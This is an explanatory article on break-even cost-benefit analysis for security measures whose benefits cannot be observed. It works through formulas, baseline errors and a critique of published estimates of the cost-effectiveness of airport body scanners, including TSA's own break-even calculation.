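# Break-even cost-benefit analysis for security measures whose benefits cannot be observed

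## What problem does break-even analysis solve?

Break-even analysis is a form of cost-benefit analysis for measures whose costs are known but whose benefits cannot be observed. The analyst calculates how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs, rather than estimating their actual size. Decision makers then judge whether the benefits could plausibly be that large. The method is well suited to security measures (any rule, device, programme or budget meant to reduce a risk) because the harm they prevent never occurs and so cannot be observed.

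Suppose an airport installs new screening machines and a year passes without an attack. The machines may have stopped a plot or deterred the plotters. Or perhaps nobody planned an attack that year, or the police arrested the plotter at home. The airport's records could look the same in every case. Ellig, Guiora and McKenzie (2006) warned in *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations*, five years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that the absence of another successful attack on American soil should not be the main measure of success. They added that an attack the next day would not by itself have discredited everything the government had done.

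A few years without an attack are weak evidence that a security measure works. Suppose that without the measure, a successful attack would come about once in twenty years, a 5% chance each year. Even if the measure is useless, there is a 77% chance of five years without a successful attack (0.95 to the fifth power). If the measure is perfect, the chance is 100%. Someone who began at fifty-fifty between "perfect" and "useless" should therefore move to only about 56% for "perfect" after those five years. Reaching 95% would take 58 years without a successful attack. These figures also assume that the 5% is correct, when it is one of the unknowns. By contrast, a town with twenty burglaries a month can put up street lights and learn fairly soon whether they help, because it has enough burglaries to count.

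Occasionally an attacker's behavior reveals the effect of a security measure. Ellig and colleagues describe a suicide bomber who was on his way to a shopping mall in Tel Aviv in the spring of 1996, noticed more guards than usual at the entrance, and blew himself up at a street intersection instead. The damage was terrible, though by their account smaller than it would have been inside the mall. The guards' effect was visible only because he attacked somewhere else. If they had deterred him entirely, they would have prevented more harm, but there would have been no evidence of it.

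### The ordinary calculation

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, have applied break-even analysis to much of American counterterrorism. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they ask whether the safety gained from such measures is worth the money. They call the more common question, whether the measures have made people safer, the wrong one, since even a single guard at a single door makes the country very slightly safer. The standard tool for their question is cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst puts a money value on what a measure achieves and compares it with the cost.

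Mueller and Stewart explain the calculation with a dangerous curve in a road. The analyst multiplies the probability of an accident in a given year, the harm an accident does, and the share of the risk that a warning sign or crash barrier would remove. The result is the yearly benefit. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of an accident is 50% each year, an accident does $1 million of harm, and a barrier would remove 60% of the risk. The barrier is then worth $300,000 a year, so the highway department should build it if it costs $200,000 a year.

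That $300,000 is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. That amount never occurs in any single year, because the accident either happens or doesn't. Similarly, a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss has an expected value of $5 million a year, even though the loss is zero in 99 years out of 100.

Accidents and attacks kill people, so the analyst also needs a money figure for deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. The name is misleading, because the figure is not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

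Ten million dollars is also the usual round figure for the value of a statistical life in recent American practice, but it is going out of date. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has a table of yearly values, adjusted for prices and real incomes. The value was $9.1 million for 2012, passed $10 million for 2017, and is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. For an attack that kills 100 people, the deaths are valued at $1 billion using the round figure and $1.42 billion using the department's 2025 figure. Using the round figure therefore makes security measures look somewhat less worthwhile.

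For a security measure, the calculation uses four quantities: the cost of the measure, the loss from one successful attack (the money value of all the harm, including deaths), the attack rate, and the risk reduction (the share of the expected loss that the measure removes). Analysts can find some of these much more easily than others.

The costs of a security measure are easier to estimate than its benefits. An agency knows its payroll and what it paid for its machines. Side effects, such as the time travellers lose in queues, take more work to estimate. Mueller and Stewart estimated that added delay from airport screening cost the United States $10 billion in 2009. An analyst can get a usable figure for such delays from passenger numbers and a value for an hour of someone's time.

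She can at least set a range for the loss. Nobody knows what the next attack would destroy, but past attacks give a fair idea of the damage the usual kinds can do. Mueller and Stewart use two figures, $100 million and $1 billion, for an attack like the car bomb that failed to go off in New York's Times Square in 2010. That range is wide, but it is still a good deal narrower than any available for the other two quantities.

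The attack rate is a guess. Mueller and Stewart recall that soon after September 2001, American intelligence put the number of al Qaeda operatives in the country at up to 5,000, and that Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later said any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over the following years. Those attacks did not happen. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the fears were unjustified, which is probably right, but a defender of the new spending could reply that the spending prevented the attacks, and the number of attacks alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

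Official analysis has not filled the gap. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created in response to the attacks, has promised under several secretaries to set its priorities by risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, attributes the difficulty of doing so largely to the great uncertainty about the threats. Mueller and Stewart searched the department's reports for likelihoods of attack and found only adjectives, such as "imminent" and "persistent". They found only one numerical estimate of risk reduction.

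Mueller and Stewart argue that a government department can estimate the attack rate, since insurers who sell cover against terrorism already stake their own money on an estimate. This is a fair point about the current risk, but an insurer's price reflects the risk with every existing measure in place. To judge one of those measures, the analyst needs to know how many attacks would succeed without it.

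### Turning the question round

Break-even analysis avoids the need to estimate an unknown quantity by calculating the value at which a measure's benefits would equal its costs. A White House report to Congress (2003) gives an example. Suppose a disease will certainly kill 3,000 people if the government does nothing. A vaccine of unknown quality will either save all of them or fail, with side effects so severe that 4,000 people die instead of 3,000. If p is the probability that the vaccine works, the expected gain from using it, in lives, is 3,000p − 1,000(1 − p), which is above zero whenever p is greater than 25%. Officials who disagree over whether p is 60% or 80% do not need to settle the question, because both values are well above 25%.

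The one-quarter threshold holds only for a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares about nothing but the average outcome. As the same report explains, a risk-averse official might refuse the vaccine at 30% for fear of doing more harm than good. With security measures, risk aversion usually pushes the other way. Going without the measure is the gamble, so a cautious government might reasonably buy one that falls somewhat short of the break-even point, where it would just pay for itself.

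Suppose a stadium's owners can hire extra guards for $10 million a year, and a successful attack there would do $500 million of harm. (These numbers are invented too.) An otherwise successful attack is one that would succeed without the extra guards but with every other precaution in place. If the guards would stop all such attacks, they break even by averting one every fifty years. Equivalently, they are worth hiring if the chance of an otherwise successful attack is at least 2% a year. If the guards would stop only half of these attacks, the minimum probability rises to 4%. If the owners instead trust an estimate of the probability, say 5% a year, but doubt how effective the guards would be, they can solve for the minimum risk reduction, which is 40%.

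The break-even result can be a number of attacks, a probability or a risk reduction, depending on which quantity the analyst leaves open. For rare attacks, the number per year and the annual probability are nearly the same. An expensive programme might have to avert three attacks a year to break even, which has to be expressed as a number because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Mueller and Stewart mostly use the number, and describe the procedure as calculating how many attacks would have to take place to justify a security expenditure.

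### Where the method came from

Accountants used break-even analysis to work out how many units a firm must sell to cover its costs long before anyone applied it to security. American regulators usually call it threshold analysis. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, recommended it in its 2003 guidance for cases where an agency cannot quantify important benefits.

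Within six months of the September 2001 attacks, OMB had cleared 41 significant regulations in response. By March 2003, according to Ellig and colleagues, it had identified 69 draft, proposed and final regulations on homeland security, 49 of them meant to reduce the risk of a future attack. In its *Draft 2003 Report to Congress*, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (2003), the branch of OMB that reviews the rules, asked the public how to improve the analysis of homeland security regulations. The White House (2005) listed 15 major rules from the previous year that lacked monetary estimates of both benefits and costs. Seven of them implemented homeland security programmes whose benefits it described as "very difficult to quantify and monetize".

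When DHS revised its 2008 dictionary of risk terms in 2010, it added entries for break-even analysis, cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life. DHS (2010) defines break-even analysis as a kind of cost-benefit analysis that looks for the "threshold value at which a policy alternative's costs equal its benefits". In its hypothetical example, a proposed security policy would have to cut the probability of attack by two orders of magnitude (99%) for its benefits to equal its cost. Officials judge this unlikely and reject the policy.

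In a note to the same entry, DHS explains that analysts have applied the technique to homeland security by calculating a minimum threat probability, and that they may also apply it to other uncertain quantities. According to the note, if decision makers believe that the actual threat is greater than the break-even value, then the expected benefits exceed the costs. Break-even analysis does not estimate the actual risk, so that belief has to come from another source. The stadium's 2% is not a forecast, because the owners calculate it from their two dollar figures alone and would get the same result however likely an attack was.

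With break-even analysis, the owners only have to judge whether the probability of an attack is above or below 2%, which is easier than estimating the probability itself. If one of them thinks it is one in 10,000 and another thinks it is one in 1,000, they disagree by a factor of ten but can still agree not to pay for the guards. If their guesses run from 1% to 5%, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, and they will have to find out more about the attackers or the guards.

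## How is the break-even point calculated?

Analysts find the break-even point with the same multiplication as in the example of the dangerous curve. For one year,

net benefit = attack rate × loss × risk reduction − cost

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) applies this formula to measures against hijacking. The attack rate counts only attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the product of the first three terms is the yearly benefit. A measure breaks even when its net benefit is zero.

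A hypothetical measure costs $100 million a year and stops 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Each successful attack would do $2 billion of harm. If attacks would succeed once every five years without the measure (0.2 a year), its benefit would be $160 million a year (0.2 × $2 billion × 40%) and its net benefit $60 million.

Instead of guessing that 0.2 attacks a year would succeed without the measure, the analyst sets the net benefit to zero and solves for that rate. The break-even rate is $100 million ÷ ($2 billion × 40%), or 0.125 attacks a year, which is one every eight years. She can solve for any other quantity in the same way, but she then needs to assume an attack rate, and the table uses 0.2.

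| Unknown | Value at break-even | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | cost ÷ (loss × risk reduction) | 0.125 a year |
| Risk reduction | cost ÷ (attack rate × loss) | 25% |
| Loss | cost ÷ (attack rate × risk reduction) | $1.25 billion |
| Cost | attack rate × loss × risk reduction | $160 million a year |

The last row gives the most that a buyer should pay for the measure. The risk-reduction row can exceed 100%, which no measure can achieve. If attacks came once every 25 years (0.04 a year), the invented measure would need a risk reduction of 125% to break even. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) take a result above 100% to mean that the regulation costs more than all the losses it could prevent. No improvement in its effectiveness would then make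 it worth the money.

### How many attacks must the measure avert?

At break-even, the hypothetical measure faces 0.125 otherwise successful attacks a year and stops 40% of them, so it averts 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The 0.05 is the annual cost divided by the loss from one attack ($100 million ÷ $2 billion). The risk reduction cancels out because the analyst divides by it to find the attack rate and then multiplies by it to find the number averted. Any measure that costs $100 million a year must therefore avert one $2 billion attack every 20 years to break even, whatever percentage of attacks it stops.

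The number of attacks that would have to occur without the measure for it to break even depends on how much the measure reduces risk. The next table shows the yearly break-even figures for the same cost and loss.

| Risk reduction | Otherwise successful attacks | Averted | Still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 80% | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
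| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A measure that stops only 10% of attacks pays for itself if there is at least one attack every two years. A measure that stops 40% still lets 60% succeed, so the public would probably call it a failure even though, at its break-even point, it would be worth its cost.

LaTourrette and Willis divide cost by loss in this way for a proposed American rule that would require travellers to show a passport or similar document at land borders. They use a cost of $425 million a year and, as one possible attack, a nuclear detonation with an average loss of $42 billion. The rule would then break even by preventing one detonation every 100 years. But a document check would stop only some of the people who might bring in a bomb. If it stopped one in twenty, the rule would break even only if there would otherwise be a detonation every five years. An official who hears only the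 number of averted attacks can easily overlook how many the measure would miss.

### Attempts and the baseline trap

Most security measures are added to existing ones. Suppose police, intelligence agencies and ordinary guards already stop 80% of attempts, where an attempt is any attack that somebody starts, whether or not it succeeds. The remaining 20% are otherwise successful attacks. For the invented measure to face 0.125 otherwise successful attacks a year, there must be 0.625 attempts a year (0.125 ÷ 20%), or about one every 19 months.

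At the break-even point, terrorists would make 25 attempts over 40 years. Existing security would stop 20 of them, the new measure would stop two more, and three would succeed. The two attacks stopped by the new measure would have caused $4 billion of harm, the same as the measure's cost over that period.

The break-even point for this measure can therefore be correctly stated as 0.625 attempts, 0.125 otherwise successful attacks or 0.05 averted attacks a year. An opponent can truthfully say that the measure makes sense only if terrorists attempt an attack at least every 19 months, while a supporter can truthfully say that it has to avert only one attack every 20 years. Both are describing the same break-even point using different baselines.

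This calculation uses the number of attacks that terrorists would attempt without the new measure. If the measure deters some attacks, the number of attempts recorded after its introduction would be too low.

Risk reduction also depends on the baseline. The hypothetical measure stops 40% of the attacks that get past existing security, which is 8% of all attempts (40% of 20%). The analyst can use either percentage, but 40% gives the break-even rate in otherwise successful attacks, while 8% gives it in attempts. Using 8% gives 0.625 attempts a year, and reporting that as 0.625 otherwise successful attacks makes the break-even rate five times too high. Reporting the 40% result as attempts makes it five times too low.

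Stewart and Mueller's 2013 paper makes this mistake. One of its measures is a lightweight barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit whenever the crew open the reinforced door in flight. Stewart and Mueller assume that the other layers of security stop 93% of hijackings and that the barrier raises this to 98%, a risk reduction of 5%. They conclude that the barriers are worth buying if there is more than one "otherwise successful" attack every 200 years. But the 5% is a share of all attempted hijackings, so the threshold of one every 200 years must also refer to attempts.

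If the barrier stops 75% of the hijackers who get past all other security measures, as the paper assumes, the break-even point is one otherwise successful attack about every 2,800 years. The barriers are therefore much more cost-effective than the paper's wording suggests. A comparison of the one-in-200-years figure with the historical record should count every hijacking plot, including those that the police broke up early.

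The same problem appears in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011), which also measures risk reduction as a share of all plots but describes the attacks as "otherwise successful". The later *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) uses a better definition. It multiplies the risk reduction by the probability of a successful attack "absent all security measures", which matches a risk reduction expressed as a share of all attempts.

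Even with the right baseline, converting between the two percentages assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that the new measure is as likely to stop an attacker who has got past the others as one who has not. Attackers who get that far are probably more careful than average, so a device that would stop 40% of all attackers on its own would probably stop fewer than 40% of those who reach it. Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that independence may not always hold, but they argue in the 2018 paper that doubling or halving the rates at which layers stop attacks has little effect on overall risk reduction. This is reassuring about the system as a whole but less so about a single layer, because the benefit of one layer depends directly on how many attackers the others let through.

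### Rates above 100%

Papers on security often call the attack rate a probability and write it as a percentage, which makes little difference when attacks are rare. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rate), where e is about 2.718. A rate of 0.05 a year means a 4.9% chance, and a rate of 0.125 means 11.8%. The gap between the rate and the chance grows as attacks become more common, so a rate of 0.625 a year means a 46% chance.

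When the break-even point is more than one attack a year, expressing it as a probability gives a figure above 100%. In the 2011 scanner study, for example, Stewart and Mueller could be 90% certain that the scanners were worth their cost only if the attack "probability" was at least 160% a year. They explain in a note to their results that this means an average of 1.6 attacks a year. The chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 80%.

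The formula needs the expected number of attacks per year (1.6), not the chance of at least one attack (80%), because a second attack in the same year does its own harm and the measure may avert that one too. Using 80% would halve the calculated benefit.

Figures somewhat below 100% are easier to misread because they could be either rates or probabilities. "60% a year" could mean 0.6 attacks a year, which gives a 45% chance of at least one, or a 60% chance of at least one, which implies a rate of 0.92 attacks a year. In Stewart and Mueller's papers, it means 0.6 attacks a year.

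"One attack every eight years" is also only an average. At that rate, there is a 37% chance of no attack in eight years and a 26% chance of two or more. Attacks may also come in clusters, as when hijackers seized four airliners on one morning in September 2001. Clustering makes a year without an attack more likely than the formula for the chance of an attack implies, but it does not change the break-even rate, which depends only on averages.

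### Costs paid up front

The formula uses a yearly cost, but many measures require a large payment at the start. The analyst has to spread that payment over the life of the equipment. Dividing by the number of years is not enough, because money spent today could have earned a return in the meantime. The usual method is to find the equal yearly payments that would repay the price with interest:

yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

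Here r is the interest rate, or discount rate, and n is the number of years. Stewart and Mueller estimated that fitting cockpit barriers to the American fleet would cost about $200 million. Spread over 20 years at 3%, that is roughly $13.5 million a year, whereas dividing the total by 20 would give only $10 million.

The $100 million a year for the invented measure could consist of $30 million for staff and $600 million for machines that last ten years. At a 3% discount rate, the machines cost about $70 million a year. At 7% they cost about $85 million, which raises the total to $115 million and the break-even rate from one attack every eight years to one every seven. The effect is much larger if the machines last only five years. They then cost $131 million a year at 3%, and with staff costs included, the measure must prevent one otherwise successful attack every five years to break even.

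LaTourrette and Willis took the border rule's annualized cost from the consulting firm Industrial Economics, which calculated it over ten years at discount rates of 3% and 7%, the rates in OMB's guidance. The 3% rate reflects people's preference for consuming sooner rather than later, and the 7% rate reflects the pre-tax return on private investment. OMB replaced its 2003 guidance in 2023 but, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, withdrew the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one.

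The analyst also has to assume how the benefit changes over those years. LaTourrette and Willis assumed that the expected loss from terrorism would stay the same throughout the decade, because they had little basis for predicting a trend. If terrorism were expected to get worse, the minimum risk reduction would be lower than theirs, because the same percentage reduction would prevent larger losses in later years.

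### When two quantities are unknown

Often the analyst trusts neither the attack rate nor the risk reduction. She can then find every pair of values at which the measure would just pay for itself, instead of a single break-even point. For the invented measure, these are all the pairs whose product is 0.05, such as a rate of 0.1 with a risk reduction of 50%, 0.125 with 40%, or 0.5 with 10%.

The break-even curve plots these pairs, with the attack rate on the horizontal axis and the risk reduction on the vertical axis. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The benefit is greater than the cost above the curve and smaller below it. The curve begins at a rate of 0.05 and a risk reduction of 100%, since at any lower rate even a perfect measure would lose money. If both axes have logarithmic scales, the curve becomes a straight line, which is easier to read when the guesses differ by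 factors of ten.

Officials can use the curve without agreeing on exact values. Suppose they think the attack rate is between 0.2 and 0.5 a year and the risk reduction is between 30% and 60%. The lowest estimates give a product of 0.06, which is above the break-even value of 0.05, so the measure is worth its cost across the whole range. If the attack rate might be as low as 0.05, the product could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.3, and the calculation can't show whether the measure is worthwhile. A narrower range for the risk reduction would not help much, because the measure would have to be perfect to break even at the lowest attack rate but would need only a 10% risk reduction at the highest. Officials would need better information about the attackers.

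LaTourrette and Willis drew a curve of this kind for the border rule. The horizontal axis shows the expected yearly loss from all terrorism in the United States, which combines the attack rate and the loss per attack. At a cost of $360 million a year, the rule would need to remove about 6% of a $6 billion yearly loss to break even, or about 70% of a $0.5 billion one. To find the relevant part of the curve, they took yearly loss estimates from a model that insurers use. Under most of their methods for valuing deaths and injuries, the loss was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion, so the rule would need to reduce the total risk by 7% to 13%.

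For a rule that is not aimed at any particular kind of attack, LaTourrette and Willis prefer to measure the break-even point against total terrorism losses. The same rule would break even if it prevented one nuclear detonation every 100 years or removed 7% to 13% of all terrorism losses, but the detonation figure leaves out every other kind of attack. It also does not account for displacement, the shift of attackers from a protected target or method to another. If a border rule moves an attack from one city to another, the total loss stays the same. However, the insurance model used to estimate total losses omits indirect economic losses and harm to people who are not at work. LaTourrette and Willis say that it probably understates the loss from terrorism, which would make the required risk reduction too high.

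If the loss from one attack is also uncertain, the analyst can draw a curve for each plausible loss. For the invented measure, the product on the curve is 0.1 if an attack causes a $1 billion loss and 0.025 if it causes a $4 billion loss. Stewart and Mueller put the same information in a grid, with possible losses across the top, possible risk reductions down the side and the break-even attack rate in each cell.

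When the size of the loss is uncertain, an analyst should average the possible losses and then calculate the break-even rate, rather than average the rates in such a grid. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be $1 billion or $3 billion. With a 40% risk reduction, the break-even rate is 0.25 a year for the smaller loss and 0.083 for the larger, an average of 0.167. But the average loss is still $2 billion, so the correct break-even rate is still 0.125, and averaging the rates overstates it by a third.

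## Were airport body scanners worth their cost?

A walk-through metal detector cannot find a bomb that contains no metal. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to the United States with explosives in his underwear and tried to set them off over American soil. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that runs U.S. airport checkpoints, had started using body scanners in 2008 and bought them in large numbers after this plot. The scanners bounce electromagnetic waves off a passenger to reveal metal and nonmetal objects hidden under clothing. If a scanner finds something, an officer usually pats down that part of the body.

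TSA had published no cost-benefit analysis when it made this decision. Stewart and Mueller provided one in their 2011 paper, which became the best-known break-even analysis of a single security device.

### The 2011 calculation

TSA planned to have 1,800 scanners by 2014. It expected the first 1,000 to cost about $650 million a year to buy, install, staff and maintain. Stewart and Mueller inferred from this that the full fleet would cost $1.2 billion a year.

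Stewart and Mueller estimated the loss if a passenger's bomb brought down one airliner. For the lower bound, 300 deaths at $6.5 million each come to about $2 billion. The aircraft and the investigation would add roughly $500 million, but many planes carry fewer than 300 people, so they kept the figure at $2 billion. The upper bound includes the wider damage to the economy. The lowest estimate of what the September 2001 attacks cost the American economy was 0.3% of a year's output, or $42 billion, which they rounded up to $50 billion. They expected one bombed airliner to do less damage than that, so the upper bound favors the scanners. The midpoint of the range is $26 billion.

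The risk reduction comes from a model of what a suicide bomber has to do. He has to get past ten layers of security before boarding, from intelligence work to the officers at the checkpoint. Stewart and Mueller assume that each layer misses him 90% of the time, which gives him a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9 to the tenth power). Once he is on board, there is a 50% chance that the crew and passengers fail to stop him, a 75% chance that the bomb goes off and a 75% chance that the explosion destroys the plane. Multiplying these probabilities gives him a 9.8% chance of success, so 90.2% of attempts fail without a scanner.

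The scanner can then defeat him in three ways. It may catch him at the checkpoint. Fear of it may lead him to choose a detonator that is harder to detect but less reliable, or to carry a bomb too small to bring down the plane. Each has a 50% chance of stopping him, so all three fail only 12.5% of the time. The bomber's chance of success drops from 9.8% to 1.2%, a risk reduction of 8.6 percentage points.

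Giving the scanner three independent chances is a favorable assumption. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, doubted that a scanner would have detected Abdulmutallab's bomb. If a scanner had only one 50% chance to catch people, at the checkpoint, the risk reduction would be 4.9%. Stewart and Mueller allow for this by using a range of 5% to 10%. The bottom of the range corresponds to a scanner that works 20% of the time at each of the three stages, and the top to a perfect scanner.

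At the midpoints of both ranges, the break-even attack rate is $1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 7.5%), or 61.5% a year. Stewart and Mueller concluded that the scanners would have to stop more than one attack every two years to be worth their cost.

### Asking for 90% certainty

The true loss and risk reduction may not be in the middle of their ranges, so Stewart and Mueller also ran a simulation. It repeatedly picked a value for each at random from its range and recorded how often the scanners' benefit exceeded their cost at a given attack rate. They did this under three assumptions about which values in each range were more likely.

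The scanners had a 10% chance of being worth their cost if the attack rate was 34% to 41% a year, depending on the assumption. The chance rose to 50% at a rate of 63% to 91% a year, and to 90% at 162% to 330%, or roughly two to three attacks a year. The scanners were never worth their cost at rates below 20% a year.

Changing the inputs did not lower the 90% figure much. With a risk reduction of up to 20%, it fell to 115–192%. Raising the lowest possible loss to $5 billion gave 131–201%, and raising the highest to $100 billion gave 89–209%.

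Stewart and Mueller suggest that a decision maker might want 90% certainty that benefits will exceed costs before spending billions of dollars. This is a much stricter test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and has an 80% chance of bringing $50 million in benefits and a 20% chance of bringing $1 billion. Its expected benefit is $240 million, so a risk-neutral government should buy it. Under the 90% rule, the government would reject it because the benefits have only a 20% chance of exceeding the cost.

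At the lowest of the 90% thresholds, 1.62 attacks a year, the scanners' expected benefit is about $3.2 billion a year, or 2.6 times their cost. At the other two thresholds, it is about four times their cost. Stewart and Mueller say in the same paper that governments should be risk-neutral and focus on average estimates, so by their own standard the relevant figure is 61.5%, not 160–330%.

The 90% rule also puts the whole burden of proof on the case for buying the scanners. Someone who wanted to be 90% sure before *refusing* them would use the 10% results, and refuse only if the attack rate were below 34% to 41% a year. I see no reason in the paper to guard more carefully against wasting money than against leaving passengers at risk.

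### How many of those attacks would have succeeded?

The 61.5% can be misread because of the baseline trap described in the last section. It is a rate of attempts, but Stewart and Mueller present it as a rate of otherwise successful attacks. The recalculation below is not in their paper, but all its inputs are.

To break even, the scanners must avert $1.2 billion of losses a year. If one attack does $26 billion of harm, they must prevent 0.046 attacks a year, or one every 22 years. Yet Stewart and Mueller write that the scanners must "deter or foil more than one otherwise successful attack every two years". Preventing one attack every two years would avert about $13 billion of losses a year, eleven times what the scanners cost.

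The break-even rate of attacks that would succeed without scanners depends on the share of them that scanners stop. In the model this share is 87.5%, since scanners cut a bomber's chance of success from 9.8% to 1.2%. The break-even rate is $1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 87.5%), or 5.3% a year, which is one such attack every 19 years. It would be 4.6% with a perfect scanner and 9.5% with the weakest scanner in Stewart and Mueller's range.

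The 61.5% is correct as an annual rate of attempts, or about one every 20 months, including plots that the police break up early. Without the scanners, roughly one in ten of these attempts would bring down a plane. The simulation results convert in the same way.

| Chance that the scanners are worth their cost | Attempts a year | Otherwise successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34–0.41 | 0.03–0.04 |
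| 50% | 0.63–0.91 | 0.06–0.09 |
| 90% | 1.6–3.3 | 0.16–0.32 |

An advantage of counting otherwise successful attacks is that the break-even rate doesn't depend on the ten existing layers of security. In one of their tests, Stewart and Mueller made those layers half as effective and the scanners more effective, which almost doubled the risk reduction, from 8.6% to 16.5% of attempts. The break-even rate of attempts therefore falls by almost half. But the break-even rate of otherwise successful attacks falls only from 5.3% to 4.7%, because it reflects only the change in the scanners. The existing layers still matter for estimating how many attacks would get through.

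Two years later, Stewart and Mueller changed their definition. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, comments to TSA written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) began the count when a bomber reaches the checkpoint with his bomb undetected. From there he fails 75% of the time without scanners and 97% of the time with them. They put the new break-even rate at 22% a year, or one successful attack every five years. They write that this differs "slightly" from the 2011 figure because of the new definition, but it is almost three times lower.

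The new figure of 22% a year has the same problem as the old one. It comes from dividing the cost by a $25 billion loss and by the rise in the failure rate from 75% to 97%, so it is the rate at which bombers reach the checkpoint. About a quarter of them would succeed without the scanners, which gives 5.5% a year, or one successful attack every 18 years. That is practically the same as the corrected 2011 result. The better definition in Stewart and Mueller's 2018 paper also supports reading the 61.5% as a rate of attempts.

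The correction weakens the argument of Harper and colleagues, who call it "an enormous stretch" to think that terrorists would go from no successes in a decade to one every five years without the scanners. If terrorists succeeded once every 18 years, a decade without a success would be more likely than not. The three claim that the scanners fail "overwhelmingly", and the corrected figure does not support that. The scanners may still not have been worth their cost, since one downed airliner from an American airport every 18 or 19 years may be more than we should expect without them.

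### TSA's own calculation

TSA published its own break-even analysis only after it lost in court. In July 2011, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled on a challenge by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. According to *CEI Sues over TSA's Body Scanners*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group that later sued as well, the judges rejected the claim that the scans were unconstitutional searches. But they held that TSA should have proposed a formal rule and invited public comment, and told it to do so promptly.

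TSA did not propose a rule until March 2013, and more than four years after its first decision the court had to order the "expeditious issuance" of the final rule, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Prevails*. The scanners stayed in use throughout.

TSA wrote in the proposal that the chance of a successful attack "generally decreases" as it deploys scanners, but it classified the analysis behind this claim. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked TSA to state how much the chance had fallen or at least provide a break-even analysis.

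Harper and colleagues had a good answer to the argument for secrecy. An analyst can begin by assuming that the scanners work perfectly. The analyst needs the secret figures on their real detection rate only if the scanners would be worth the money under that assumption.

TSA added the analysis to its final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). The analysis considers a bomb that destroys one of five types of aircraft and kills everyone on board. The loss is the price of the plane, plus the cost of the emergency response, plus $9.1 million for each death on a typically full flight. TSA divides this loss by the yearly cost of the scanners, $204.57 million, to find how often they must prevent such an attack to break even. The table gives TSA's results, along with results that TSA did not calculate, which use Stewart and Mueller's cost and average loss.

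| Aircraft or estimate | Loss from one attack | One averted attack every… at TSA's cost ($205 million) | One averted attack every… at Stewart and Mueller's cost ($1.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | 5.25 years | 11 months |
| Airbus A320 | $1.3 billion | 6.4 years | 13 months |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1.4 billion | 7 years | 14 months |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | 13.6 years | 2.3 years |
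| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | 23.5 years | 4 years |
| Stewart and Mueller's average | $26 billion | 127 years | 22 years |

The corrected 22 years from the 2011 paper falls within TSA's "5.25 to 23.5 years" only by coincidence. Stewart and Mueller's cost is almost six times TSA's, and their average loss is between five and 24 times as large. The choice between the two losses matters more than anything else in the table. TSA counted only direct losses and acknowledged that this understates the benefit, because fear of flying also harms the economy. Stewart and Mueller's $26 billion is mostly indirect loss and is the midpoint of a very wide range.

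TSA's cost estimate was lower mainly because it counted 793 scanners rather than 1,800 and because its cost per scanner was less than half of Stewart and Mueller's. TSA included only the extra cost compared with metal detectors, and for the final rule it cut its estimate of yearly staff costs from $216 million to $117 million by using the hours the scanners actually ran. Its $205 million is also an average over 2008 to 2017, which includes early years with few scanners. For 2015 to 2017 alone, the figure is $236 million, which would shorten the interval for a 737-700 from 5.25 years to 4.6.

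TSA's intervals are the times between averted attacks, and TSA did not say what share of attacks the scanners would stop. If the scanners stop half, they break even only if there is at least one attack on a 737-700 every 2.6 years that would succeed without them.

TSA also did not estimate the actual attack rate. It listed four plots that used non-metallic explosives: the shoe bomb of 2001, the underwear bomb of 2009, two bombs in printer cartridges in 2010 and another underwear device in 2012. These plots show that terrorists wanted to destroy airliners this way, but they are weak evidence about attacks that scanners in American airports would stop. The 2001 and 2009 bombers boarded abroad, and the printer cartridges were shipped as cargo, which passenger scanners don't check.

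### Time, radiation and privacy

Stewart and Mueller's 2011 analysis left out the cost of delays. In their 2013 comments, Harper and colleagues calculated that if worry about delays led people to allow one extra minute per flight, the lost time would be worth $484 million a year, based on 726 million boardings and a value of $40 an hour for passengers' time. That would shorten the interval in the corrected calculation from 22 years to about 15. The one minute is an assumption, and the number of boardings includes connecting passengers, who usually go through security only once.

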